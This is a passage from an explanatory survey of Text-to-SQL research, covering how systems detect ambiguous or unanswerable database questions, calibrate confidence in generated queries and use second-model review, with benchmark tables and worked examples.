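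Xu and colleagues compared the method with giving a single answer, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Decide-Then-Answer returned every interpretation for 29 percentage points more of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions and for 63 points more of SpecBridge's open requests. The second gain looks larger than it should, because a system that returns one query can't return both results and so scores zero. A single prompt that asks for all interpretations is a tougher comparison. The table shows how many requests got every interpretation:

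| Method | SpecBridge: Sonnet | SpecBridge: GPT-6 Sol | AMBROSIA: Sonnet | AMBROSIA: GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0 of 111 | 0 of 111 | 9 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
| One prompt for all interpretations | 64 of 111 | 47 of 111 | 26 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 78 of 111 | 62 of 111 | 32 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

Compared with the single prompt, the gain is about 13 points on SpecBridge and 14 on AMBROSIA.

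Extra results could also clutter the replies to clear requests. Xu and colleagues measured this by precision, the share of returned queries that are correct when the request is clear. Compared with giving a single answer, precision rose by 4.4 points on SpecBridge and fell by 0.3 on AMBROSIA, where the standard error of 3.7 means a real loss is possible. Precision did not clearly fall because the model first decides whether the request leaves a choice. It found none in 86% to 90% of SpecBridge's specific requests, so it gave those one answer. Adding this step to an older method that always lists several interpretations raised precision by 14.3 points and hardly changed the share of questions for which the method found every interpretation.

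### Showing both answers or asking

Showing the alternatives can save the user a reply. Xu and colleagues simulated a user who has one interpretation in mind and states it if the system's first response doesn't include it. When one in five AMBROSIA questions was ambiguous, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asked a clarifying question, and 15 fewer than one that gave a single answer. On SpecBridge's requests, it needed 41 and 22 fewer. It also ended with a correct answer more often than either of the other systems, by 3 to 13 requests per 100.

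Much of the saving comes from false alarms. Only 20 in every 100 AMBROSIA questions were ambiguous, so a saving of 35 turns per 100 questions means that the system that asks for clarification must have asked about at least 15 clear ones. Both systems relied on the same initial decision about whether a question left a choice open. When a clear question was wrongly flagged, one system made the user answer a needless question, while the other only showed an extra result. A more accurate detector would reduce the second system's advantage.

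After the user chooses an interpretation, it also helps to keep their original wording and add a clause stating the choice. Some commercial assistants rewrite the whole request instead. In a test with 363 interpretations, adding one clause gave the correct result 80.7% of the time, about as often as a request that had been specific from the start. Two kinds of rewriting were 8.5 and 10.5 points less accurate. The rewrites usually preserved the user's choice but lost another detail, most often a formula, an output column or a join.

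The method averaged 2.5 to 3.1 model calls per request and still failed to return every interpretation for more than half of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. SpecBridge also tests only one choice at a time. A real question may leave three choices open. With two options each, that makes eight interpretations, which is twice the method's limit and more revenue figures than most managers would want to read. The simulated user always recognizes the intended interpretation, but a manager may never have thought about whether pending orders count.

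Decide-Then-Answer also has no step for declining to answer. The sales database lacks the costs needed to calculate profit margin under any of the several definitions. If the model writes a query for each definition anyway, the manager may get several wrong tables instead of one.

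## Detecting a problem before the query is written

A system can avoid those wrong tables by comparing the question with the schema before it writes any SQL. The schema is enough to show that the sales database has no cost column. An early check also saves work, because the system doesn't have to generate, repair or vote on candidate queries for a question it refuses. But a check that looks only at tables and columns will miss some unanswerable questions, such as "Revenue in 2015", because they fit the schema.

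### Labeling words that match nothing or too much

The model that Wang and colleagues trained takes in a question, a table's column names and its cell values, and labels every word of the question:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| COL | Names a column | "region" in the sales database |
| VAL | Names a value | "North" |
| AMB | Matches several columns or values | "rating", when a film table has three rating columns |
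| UNK | Matches nothing | "profit margin" |
| O | Any other word | "show", "the" |

If any word gets the label AMB or UNK, a template turns the label into a reply. For "rating", the reply lists the three columns. For "profit margin", the manager would learn that the phrase matches nothing in the table. In a user study, Wang and colleagues found that such explanations were enough to correct 90% of flawed questions. The other 10% needed outside knowledge.

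The training questions had no word-by-word labels, so the researchers derived them from their edited tables. They labeled a word UNK if it had referred to a deleted column and AMB if it had referred to a duplicated one. A second model, which matches words to the columns in the reference query, supplied approximate labels for the rest.

They then tested the model on edited tables and on about 3,000 real questions from their product, which they had kept out of training. The table compares it with simple string matching, which flags a phrase that resembles several names or none:

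| Test questions | Method | Accuracy on AMB | Accuracy on UNK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited tables | String matching | 57.8% | 60.7% |
| Edited tables | Trained model | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Real questions | String matching | 52.4% | 43.6% |
| Real questions | Trained model | 75.2% | 70.2% |

The trained model lost 8 to 10 points on real questions. String matching lost 17 points on words that match nothing, probably because real users are less likely to use a column's exact name. The trained model still kept most of its accuracy on tables outside its training data, and few of the later methods have been tested this way.

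These figures are per word, and the study doesn't report how many sound questions the model flagged. One wrong label is enough to flag a question, so if each word had a 1% chance of being wrongly labeled AMB or UNK, the system would flag about 10% of sound ten-word questions.

In more than half of the errors the researchers examined, the label covered too few or too many words. A reply about "profit" instead of "profit margin" would still be useful. A more serious limitation is that the method can only label words that appear in the question. In "revenue last quarter", "revenue" matches `amount` but no word refers to `status`, so the method has nothing to mark as ambiguous.

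Newer systems still use word matching. *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records* (2026) links a phrase to a column if the phrase's words make up at least half of the column's name, and keeps all the candidates in a tie. By this rule, "capacity" would match both standing capacity and seating capacity. The language model that writes the query receives both candidates, but it can choose one without reporting the ambiguity.

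### Worked refusals and similar cases

A model can be prompted to make the comparison without any training. In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Llama 3.3 70B the schema of OncoMX, a cancer research database with 25 tables and 106 columns. The prompt also contained rules on when to refuse and a few worked examples, some answered with a query and some with a refusal. The model had to return either SQL or the words "unanswerable question".

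To choose the examples, a program converts every stored question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the stored questions whose numbers are closest to those of the new question.

The researchers had GPT-4o propose unanswerable questions and selected 80 of them by hand, ten of each kind. The rules alone led the model to refuse 37% of the 80. With both types of worked example, it refused almost 80%, but the results varied greatly by kind:

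| Kind | Example | Refused with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond SQL | Why does a gene cause cancer in only some patients? | Nearly all |
| Missing column | What is the 3D structure of a gene's protein? | Nearly all |
| Outside the subject | Which biomarkers appear in the 2023 Nobel Prize research? | Nearly all |
| Missing context | "What are the genes that cause it?" | 10 of 10 |
| Vague comparison | "Which biomarkers are more reliable?" | 9 of 10 |
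| Missing value | Which genes are overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues"? | 5 of 10 |
| Ambiguous column | "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" | 3 of 10 |

The model recognized ambiguous values, such as "growth" in a request for genes linked to growth, more easily than ambiguous columns. When several columns could hold a requested score, it usually picked one of them and wrote the query. Missing values are hard to detect because the schema lists the columns but not all the values in them.

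With only ten questions of each kind, one reply changes a score by ten points. The example refusals came from the same set of 80, excluding the question being asked. A question about a missing column could therefore appear next to a very similar one from the same generator, marked as unanswerable. Questions from a company's users will be less consistent, so the 80% is probably too high for them.

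Accuracy on 99 answerable questions about the same database was about 60% with or without refusals among the examples. Examples of answerable questions alone helped detection slightly more than refusals alone (an average of 49% against 43%). Perhaps working queries show the model what the database contains, which makes it easier to detect what is missing.

*RAG-based Unanswerable Question Detection in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2025) also uses retrieval of similar cases, in this case to detect unanswerable questions in clinical databases. The PromptMind team, which came second in the 2024 competition on hospital records, retrieved similar questions and their queries for three language models. According to Lee and colleagues, it returned a query only if all three models agreed.

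Questions with similar wording can need different data. The sales database has no cost column, so it can be used to answer "revenue by region" but not "profit margin by region." Stored refusals also go out of date. If the company adds a cost column, an old refusal of the margin question becomes a misleading example.

### Training a model on its own refusals

The 2024 competition provided more training data than a prompt can hold. Lee and colleagues took the questions from a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital. Earlier work had filtered out most of the poll's unanswerable questions using word patterns and the model's own scores, so the organizers added harder ones from TrustSQL. They also kept 34 of the 134 templates for answerable questions out of the training data, so that a system couldn't treat every unfamiliar question as unanswerable.

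Three teams put a separate detector in front of the model that wrote the SQL. One used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. The three teams scored between 36 and 44 when ten points were deducted for an error. The four best teams all fine-tuned ChatGPT and scored between 59 and 81. The comparison is weak evidence about separate detectors, because the teams that used them mostly relied on smaller models.

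The winning method comes from Jo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *LG AI Research & KAIST at EHRSQL 2024*. Only 450 of the 5,124 training questions were unanswerable, so they had a model label more:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to return a query for an answerable question and the word "null" for an unanswerable one.
2. They ran it on the competition's development and test questions, which came without answers.
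3. They added the questions that got "null" to the training data as unanswerable, and fine-tuned the model again.
4. They filtered the finished queries, refusing those that failed or returned nothing and those that the model was least certain about.

The fourth step did much of the work. The scores that Jo and colleagues report for the 1,163 development questions imply these counts:

| Version | Correct responses | Errors |
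|---|---|---|
| No filter | 940 | 175 |
| Refuse queries that fail or return nothing | 1,093 | 10 |
| Also refuse the 7% with the most uncertain token | 1,051 | 2 |

A filter can only turn queries into refusals, so the 153 extra correct responses in the second row must be refusals of unanswerable questions. After two rounds of training, the model had therefore still written queries for at least 153 of the 232 unanswerable questions and recognized at most 79.

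With both filters in place, explaining in the instructions when to return "null" also reduced the errors, from 14 to 2. The experiments vary the model, the instructions and the filters, but not the second round of training, so its contribution is unknown.

A company could run a second round of training on last month's questions, but this would also train the model on its own mistakes. Every question the model wrongly refused would go into the training data as unanswerable, and the next model would be more likely to refuse similar questions.

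### Why a confident model can pick the wrong column

The last filter measures the entropy of each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. It removed 8 errors but also 42 correct responses, so it is worth using only if avoiding one error matters more than keeping about five correct responses.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, found that such probabilities were useless for schema linking. Their system, RTS, fine-tunes DeepSeek-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to list the tables and columns a question needs. On BIRD, the model gave its chosen tokens probabilities close to 1 for both correct and incorrect links.

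Fine-tuning helps to explain this. Each training question has one reference list, and the model's training score improves as it puts more probability on the next token of that list, even if another column would also be reasonable. After thousands of examples, the model puts nearly all the probability on each token it writes, even when its choice is wrong.

The finding does not apply to every fine-tuned model, since the entropy filter worked to some extent on GPT-3.5 Turbo. *CHS-SQL* (2026) also uses token probabilities for schema linking, but compares whole lists of tables and columns. It generates several candidate lists, selects among them by probability, and merges those that remain. This makes the query writer less likely to lack a column it needs. However, the system responds to uncertainty by supplying more columns, without telling the user that it was uncertain.

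### Branching points and hidden states

RTS looks for the token where a list goes wrong. Suppose the correct list is `region, amount` and the model writes `region, status`. The first token that differs from the correct list, here the start of `status`, is a branching point. During training, the researchers replace it with the correct token and let the model continue, to see whether it goes wrong again. More than 90% of the faulty lists on BIRD had only one or two branching points, and correcting them was enough to produce the right list.

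Some branching points come from ambiguity rather than error. One BIRD question asks for the race with the shortest first lap, which could mean the race's name or its number. The reference uses only one, so a model that picks the other reaches a branching point by definition.

Chen and colleagues use the model's hidden states to find these points without a reference. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. The researchers recorded these states for questions with known links and labeled each token as a branching point or not. They then trained a small classifier for each layer and kept the five best.

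On BIRD, these classifiers scored a randomly chosen branching point higher than a randomly chosen ordinary token about 97% of the time. The hidden states therefore contain information about likely errors that the output probabilities don't show.

### Conformal prediction with 19 tokens

Each classifier outputs a probability, and the system needs a cutoff for stopping. Conformal prediction sets one from held-out examples with known labels, called the calibration set, so as to limit how often it rules out the true label. Take an error level α of 0.1 and, to keep the numbers small, 19 calibration tokens:

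1. For each token, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true label from 1. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18. If the three highest are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.90, this is 0.65.
3. For a new token, keep every label whose probability is at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

RTS treats a token as a branching point whenever that label is among those kept:

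| Probability of a branching point | Probability of an ordinary token | Labels kept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | Ordinary | Continue |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | Both | Stop |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Branching point | Stop |

A simple cutoff of 0.5 would have let the second token through.

The guarantee holds if the new token comes from the same source as the other 19. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the true label is kept. The true label is therefore kept at least 90% of the time, however good or bad the classifier is. A bad classifier keeps both labels more often, which leads to more needless stops.

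RTS combines five classifiers by a kind of majority vote. The vote can exclude the true label only if at least half of the classifiers exclude it. Each classifier does so at most 10% of the time (α = 0.1), so on average at most 10% of them are wrong. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least half are wrong is at most 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. The vote is therefore guaranteed to keep the true label at least 80% of the time, or 1 − 2α. The guarantee would be much stronger if the classifiers made independent mistakes, but they all examine the same token in the same model.

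### What the guarantee leaves out

The 80% is an average over all tokens, most of which are not branching points. If only 2% of tokens were branching points, a detector that missed all of them could still be right on 98% of tokens. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes RTS as guaranteeing that its alarms cover the true points of ambiguity, which is more than the theorem proves. A guarantee about branching points alone would need a calibration set of only branching points.

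On BIRD, the share of branching points that RTS caught was above the theoretical level at every error level tested.

The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. A company breaks this assumption when it adds tables or a new department starts using the tool. A variant of RTS gives more weight to similar calibration examples and has a looser guarantee, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on data that change over time.

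Most importantly for unanswerable questions, every question in the experiments had a correct list of tables and columns. RTS restricts the model to names that exist in the schema, so for "profit margin by region" it has to list columns even though every one it could choose for cost is wrong. The classifiers might detect the problem, but they were not trained on any examples of it.

### RTS with and without human help

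Without help, RTS refuses a question as soon as it detects a branching point. Another version first asks a second fine-tuned model whether the suspect table or column is relevant, and stops only if the answer is no. The researchers tested tables and columns separately on BIRD:

| Method | Tables: questions answered | Tables: lists correct | Columns: questions answered | Columns: lists correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
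| Never refuse | 100% | 79.7% | 100% | 75.3% |
| Refuse at a branching point | 68.1% | 98.9% | 64.5% | 97.4% |
| Let a second model decide | 86.9% | 90.8% | 79.7% | 89.8% |

"Lists correct" is the share of answered questions for which the lists were correct. Refusing at every suspected branching point makes the answers very reliable, but in each test it meant needlessly refusing about 13% of all questions. The second model avoids most of those false refusals but lets more errors through.

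The third option is to ask a person whether the suspect table or column is relevant and, if it isn't, which one is. RTS then continues from the corrected name. With this help, 96.9% of the table lists and 96.0% of the column lists on BIRD were correct. RTS requested help on roughly a third of the questions, and about four in ten of those requests were unnecessary.

These figures assume that the person answers correctly. In a separate study with 20 students, those who knew no SQL got 93.3% of column lists correct, compared with 95.8% for those who knew it. But on the hardest questions, the accuracy of students without SQL in judging columns fell to 89%. One difficulty was column names such as `T-BIL`, which stands for total bilirubin, a blood test result. A sales manager would have the same trouble with a column called `amt_nt_2`.

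The successor, RTS+, adds a graphical interface in which users confirm links and check queries. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* reports that users could get perfect scores on selected sets of queries after answering a few questions. This demonstration on selected queries doesn't show how often users would need to step in at work.

### LatentRefusal's probe on a frozen model

RTS examines the model while it writes the list of columns. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the decision earlier, before the model has written anything. It gives the schema and the question to an open model with 8 billion parameters, either Llama 3.1 or Qwen 3. The model is frozen, meaning that training does not change it. A small network, called a probe, takes the hidden states from one middle layer and outputs the probability that the question is answerable.

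The difficulty is that the schema takes up most of the prompt, while the evidence of a problem may involve only a word or two. Averaging all the hidden states would bury that evidence. The probe therefore processes them first, through four layers of its own. Each layer lets the tokens exchange information, transforms each token separately, and then adds the output of a gate:

new state = old state + *W*₃(SiLU(*W*₁ · old state) × (*W*₂ · old state))

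The three *W*s are tables of numbers learned in training, and the multiplication in the middle works position by position. The SiLU function gives values near zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. Where the first factor is near zero, the gate adds almost nothing. The probe can thus learn to suppress routine parts of the schema and strengthen signs of a mismatch, such as a phrase with no corresponding column. It then averages the processed states and converts the result into a probability.

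If the probability is below a threshold, the system refuses. The researchers set the threshold using development data, and a company could raise it so that the system refuses more often. The probe adds about 2 milliseconds to the 52 the model takes to process the prompt.

Ren and colleagues count ambiguous questions as unanswerable. The table compares their method's F1 scores with those of the earlier probe SAPLMA and a prompt that asks the larger model DeepSeek-Chat to judge the question.

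| Benchmark | LatentRefusal, Llama | LatentRefusal, Qwen | SAPLMA, Qwen | DeepSeek-Chat prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Enterprise (Chinese business data) | 99.6 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| AMBROSIA | 80.2 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 70.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86.6 | 88.6 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| TriageSQL | 87.7 | 87.1 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| Average | 88.5 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 |

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and involves no databases. Excluding it shrinks LatentRefusal's overall lead over SAPLMA on Qwen from 4.2 points to 1.7. The business data are easy, since a plain prompt scores 97.2 on them. AMBROSIA is the hardest test, and there SAPLMA, the older probe, does slightly better than LatentRefusal on Qwen.

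A probe with an F1 of 87.1 can also refuse many answerable questions. On TriageSQL, the probe on Qwen had a recall of 99.8%, a precision of 77.2% and an accuracy of 85.0%. These figures imply that about half the test questions were unanswerable and that the probe refused about 30% of the answerable ones. If one in ten of a company's questions were unanswerable, the same probe would make about 100 correct refusals and 270 false ones per 1,000 questions. Adjusting the threshold so that the probe refuses less often would reduce the false refusals but miss more unanswerable questions.

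The evidence for the design is weaker than the evidence that hidden states are useful. Removing the gate lowered F1 on TriageSQL from 87.1 to 85.4, and taking the states from the last layer instead of a middle one lowered it to 86.5. With 300 test questions, differences of that size could be due to chance. A simpler probe with no layers of its own scored 70.4, so some processing of the states helps.

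The researchers report that the probe can miss a flaw when the schema has a similar but wrong column, such as gross profit in place of revenue, or when the answer depends on a long chain of joins. Both situations are common in company databases, and a similar column also makes a wrong number plausible.

### Databases the detector has not seen

LatentRefusal must be trained separately for each group of datasets. Ren and colleagues trained one probe on all six areas of their business data but never trained a probe on one benchmark and tested it on another. They acknowledge that generalization is a limitation and say retraining takes only about 300 examples and ten minutes on one data-center GPU. For a company, the main expense would be finding 300 typical questions, including enough flawed ones, and having someone who knows the database label them.

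Separate training also lets the probe learn patterns specific to a benchmark, such as AMBROSIA's templates or differences between the datasets from which Zhang and colleagues took TriageSQL's questions.

The competition on hospital records used a single database, so its results don't show how well the systems would work at another hospital. *EHRSQL* (2023), which introduced the original questions, had cautioned that the two it used might be too few to test a model on new databases.

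RTS provides better evidence that classifiers can work on new schemas, at least when all the questions are answerable. On Spider's unfamiliar test databases, it answered 88.7% of the questions and got 99.7% of the table lists right. A full test would use unfamiliar databases and include both flawed questions and the sound ones they came from.

Both RTS and LatentRefusal also need the hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their leading models. This restricts the choice of detector more than the choice of query writer, because a company could run a small open model to check each question and send those that pass to a stronger closed model. The check would add a pass through the small model, which may not be able to take in a large schema. The LatentRefusal experiments limited prompts to 2,048 tokens, too few for a schema with thousands of columns.

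### Correct columns, wrong calculation

Even perfect schema linking leaves many queries wrong. Chen and colleagues gave two small models different lists of tables and columns and measured execution accuracy on BIRD:

| Tables and columns supplied | DeepSeek-7B | CodeS-15B |
|---|---|---|
| Best published method for the model | 55.8% | 58.5% |
| RTS with human help | 64.7% | 65.2% |
| Exactly those in the reference query | 66.2% | 66.3% |

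Human help greatly improved the models' results, bringing them almost to the level they reached with perfect lists of tables and columns. Even with those lists, about a third of the queries didn't match the reference. Some of those references are wrong, and today's models write better SQL, so the share would be smaller now.

Part of the remainder comes from choices that remain open even when the right columns are known. Both ways of averaging a film's daily rental price use the same two columns, price and days. RTS would confirm those columns and continue, whichever formula the model then wrote. The same is true of choosing between counting orders and counting customers, since `customer_id` is the right column for both.

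LatentRefusal could in principle learn to flag ambiguous questions, because its probe evaluates the whole request, but it would need training examples labeled as ambiguous.

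## Estimating whether a finished query can be trusted

Once the model has written a query, a system can check the query's formula as well as its columns. It can examine the probabilities the model assigned to the query, prompt the model to rate its confidence, generate more queries and compare them, have a second model review the SQL, or run the query and look for errors and odd results.

Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared these signals on 800 BIRD questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and the most frequent one was right 45% of the time. The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a signal scores a randomly chosen correct query higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

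| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Sampled queries return the same result | 0.613 |
| The model's stated confidence, after revising its query | 0.637 |
| Average token probability (on a log scale) | 0.669 |
| Sampled queries are identical as text | 0.675 |
| Review by GPT-4o | 0.770 |
| Review by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 |
| Both reviews combined | 0.822 |

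A successful run is poor evidence that a query is correct, because wrong queries usually run too. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined 667 errors that the model CodeS made on BIRD and found that 658 were valid SQL with the wrong meaning.

Failed and empty queries are more informative when some questions are unanswerable, as the winning system in the competition on hospital records showed. Richardson's test could not show this benefit because BIRD's questions all have answers. The benefit disappears if the model finds a substitute query that runs. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed data that spreadsheet questions needed or made the data contradictory. Models often carried on with a calculation that ran but that the data did not support. The best of eight models, GPT-5.5, earned 24.21% of the points under a scoring system that gave one point for a full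 refusal and half a point for a hedged guess.

Models can also overstate their confidence. After reviewing its own queries, GPT-4o-mini gave 99% of them a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 46.8% were correct.

### Token probabilities and calibration

A query has many tokens, so a system has to combine their probabilities into one score. Suppose a query has 30 tokens, 29 with a probability of 0.98 and one, a column name, with 0.5. The average is 0.96, which is too high to show that the column name is uncertain. The product is 0.28, but it would be only 0.56 even without the column name, because each additional token with a probability below 1 lowers the product.

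Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, exclude tokens that don't affect the query's meaning, such as extra spaces, from their confidence score. They also add together the probabilities of equivalent spellings, such as `!=` and `<>`, since the choice between them doesn't change the meaning. On Spider and BIRD, this score worked better than stated confidence or agreement for all four models they tested. Richardson found a plain average of log-probabilities no better than agreement, perhaps because it weights every token equally.

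A score is calibrated if it matches how often queries with that score are correct, so that 80% of the queries with a score of 0.8 are right. The threshold rule for answering assumes that scores are calibrated. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the queries into bins by score, measures the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of queries in each bin. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence averaged 0.97, but its accuracy was 0.468 and its ECE was 0.501.

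Platt scaling corrects a raw score *s* with two weights, which a program fits on queries already labeled as right or wrong:

new score = sigmoid(*w*₀ + *w*₁ × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With weights of −1 and 0.5, for instance, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.62 and a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.79. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports these results for Llama 3.1 8B on Spider:

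| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.416 | 0.712 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.044 | 0.712 |
| Platt scaling with clause frequencies | 0.024 | 0.748 |

Platt scaling made the scores much better calibrated but left the AUROC unchanged, because it keeps the queries in the same order. If a system gave every query the same score, equal to the system's average accuracy, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which queries to show. On BIRD, Platt scaling came close to this for the same model, giving most queries a score of about 0.3.

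Better ranking requires new information. The last row of the table adds how many of 20 other queries for the same question contain each clause. In one example, a query selected a shipment number instead of an invoice number, and only 15% of the other queries contained that clause.

Calibration also applies only to questions like those used to fit the weights. Spider and BIRD have no deliberately unanswerable questions, so a score of 0.8 from a system calibrated on them doesn't mean a query for "profit margin by region" has an 80% chance of being right.

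### Ten queries that share an assumption

To measure agreement, a system has the model write several queries with some randomness, runs them, and groups them by result. If *p*ᵢ is the share of queries in group *i*, the entropy of the groups is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Suppose the model writes ten queries for "revenue last quarter". Seven count all orders and return $4.8 million, and three count only completed orders and return $4.2 million. The entropy is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) = 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two groups, so the system has reason to ask which figure the manager means. But the ten queries might all agree:

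| Question | Results of the ten queries | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue last quarter | Seven return $4.8 million, three return $4.2 million | 0.88 |
| Revenue last quarter | All ten include pending orders | 0 |
| Profit margin by region | All ten return revenue shares | 0 |
| Revenue in 2015 | All ten return NULL | 0 |

In the last three rows, the method reports complete certainty, although the manager would get an unexplained choice, a wrong table and a misleading blank.

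Agreement among the ten queries measures how consistently the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct. All ten come from the same model and prompt, so they tend to repeat the same assumptions. If the model includes pending orders 99% of the time, all ten queries will include them about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), whether or not they should be counted.

In Richardson's test, agreement worked worst on the simpler queries, where the model's answers often agreed but were wrong. Its AUROC on those queries was 0.638, compared with 0.755 for a review by GPT-4o. Outside databases, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence.

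Token probabilities might help, since *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a model can repeat a wrong answer while giving it a low probability. Richardson saw token probabilities help in earlier tests on single tables, but not on BIRD.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the user sees. It is 0.88 whether the system shows the $4.8 million that seven queries support or the $4.2 million that three support. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) therefore measures the share of queries that agree with the displayed answer, which would be 0.7 or 0.3 here, though it found that the difference rarely matters in practice. It also counts two results as equal if one merely adds columns to the other, so a list of customer names matches a list of the same names with numbers.

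Some systems add checks that do not depend on agreement between queries. *VeriPIE* (2026) groups queries by result but also flags a query that uses `AVG(x)` when the question specified `SUM(x)/COUNT(*)`. This substitution leaves orders without a price out of the average, and ten queries could easily all contain it.

### Selective classifiers on Spider and EHRSQL

A selective classifier uses a confidence score to decide whether to show a query or withhold it. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) tested this with five systems: two sizes of the older model T5, two versions of Llama 3 8B, and a system that prompts GPT-4 with similar examples. For the T5 and Llama models, the score was the highest entropy of any token in the query, on the principle that one wrong part can make the whole query wrong. GPT-4 didn't provide the full probability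 distribution for each token, so its score was the average log-probability of the query's tokens.

The researchers ran four tests on the systems. Three used a cleaned version of Spider, one with new databases, one with new query structures and one with longer queries than in training. The fourth used EHRSQL, which has one hospital database and includes unanswerable questions. The researchers fitted each classifier on part of the test questions and evaluated it on the rest.

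The best of three classifiers assumed that the scores of correct and wrong queries form two overlapping bell curves, and assigned each query to the likelier one. On average, it withheld 79.8% of the wrong queries. But it also withheld so many good ones that the share of questions with a correct answer fell from about 61% to 25%. The extended version of *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* gives results for each system, including these:

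| System and test | Correct before | Wrong queries withheld | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, EHRSQL | 68.7% | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 system, EHRSQL | 54.2% | 79.3% | 43.7% |
| T5-large, new Spider databases | 63.4% | 79.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4 system, new Spider databases | 76.5% | 98.2% | 18.8% |

On the new databases, the GPT-4 system discarded about 58 correct queries and 23 wrong ones per 100 questions. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than losing 2.5 correct answers. On EHRSQL, T5-large discarded about 3 correct queries and 22 wrong ones.

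The difference probably has another cause besides the change of databases. EHRSQL also has unanswerable questions, and the classifiers caught queries for those more often than wrong queries for answerable questions. Somov and Tutubalina conclude that models are more confident when they answer a relevant question wrongly than when they answer an irrelevant one. A question about missing data often looks unlike anything in the training examples, which would spread out the model's probabilities. If so, the question about "revenue in 2015" would be hard to catch because its wording is familiar.

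The choice of classifier matters too. With a simple cutoff, the GPT-4 system had 31.5% correct answers on the new databases instead of 18.8%, but it withheld only 88% of the wrong queries. Longer or more complex wrong queries did not get lower confidence, so a company can't rely on the confidence score to flag complicated mistakes.

### Review by a second model

A reviewing model gets the question, the schema and the query, and judges whether the query answers the question. Richardson found that this review worked especially well for ratios and percentages, where GPT-4o-mini wrote correct queries only 28% of the time. GPT-4o's review had an AUROC of 0.813 on those questions. Reviews by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only moderately correlated (0.43), so combining them helped. After rescaling, the combined score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.031.

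Even so, few answers were safe to show. With all the signals combined, the system could answer 27% of the questions with an error rate of 24%, or 9% of them with an error rate of 14%. With agreement alone, no cutoff brought the error rate as low as 40%. A stronger query-writing model would let the system answer more questions, but its mistakes may also be harder to find. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed queries by the stronger GPT-4.1-mini instead of its own, its AUROC fell from 0.724 to 0.677.

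A company can also train a smaller reviewer on its own labeled queries. Richardson's trained reviewers scored 0.77 to 0.80 on familiar databases but about 0.66 on new ones, where GPT-4o scored 0.71 without such training. *TraceSQL* (2026) trains a checker on 67 measurable features, including signs that the question is ambiguous, so that a person can trace each verdict. But its training labels come from matches with a reference query, so the checker can also learn BIRD's unstated conventions.

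*NL2SQL-BUGs* tests reviewers directly, with 1,019 correct and 999 wrong queries that three systems wrote for BIRD questions. Two doctoral students sorted the errors into 31 types. Six models of 2024 and early 2025 judged 75.16% of the queries correctly on average. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same accuracy, 76.81%, but made opposite mistakes:

| Reviewer | Wrong queries rejected | Correct queries accepted |
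|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.3% | 86.2% |

If nine in ten queries were correct, GPT-4o would reject about 85 wrong queries and 284 correct ones per 1,000.

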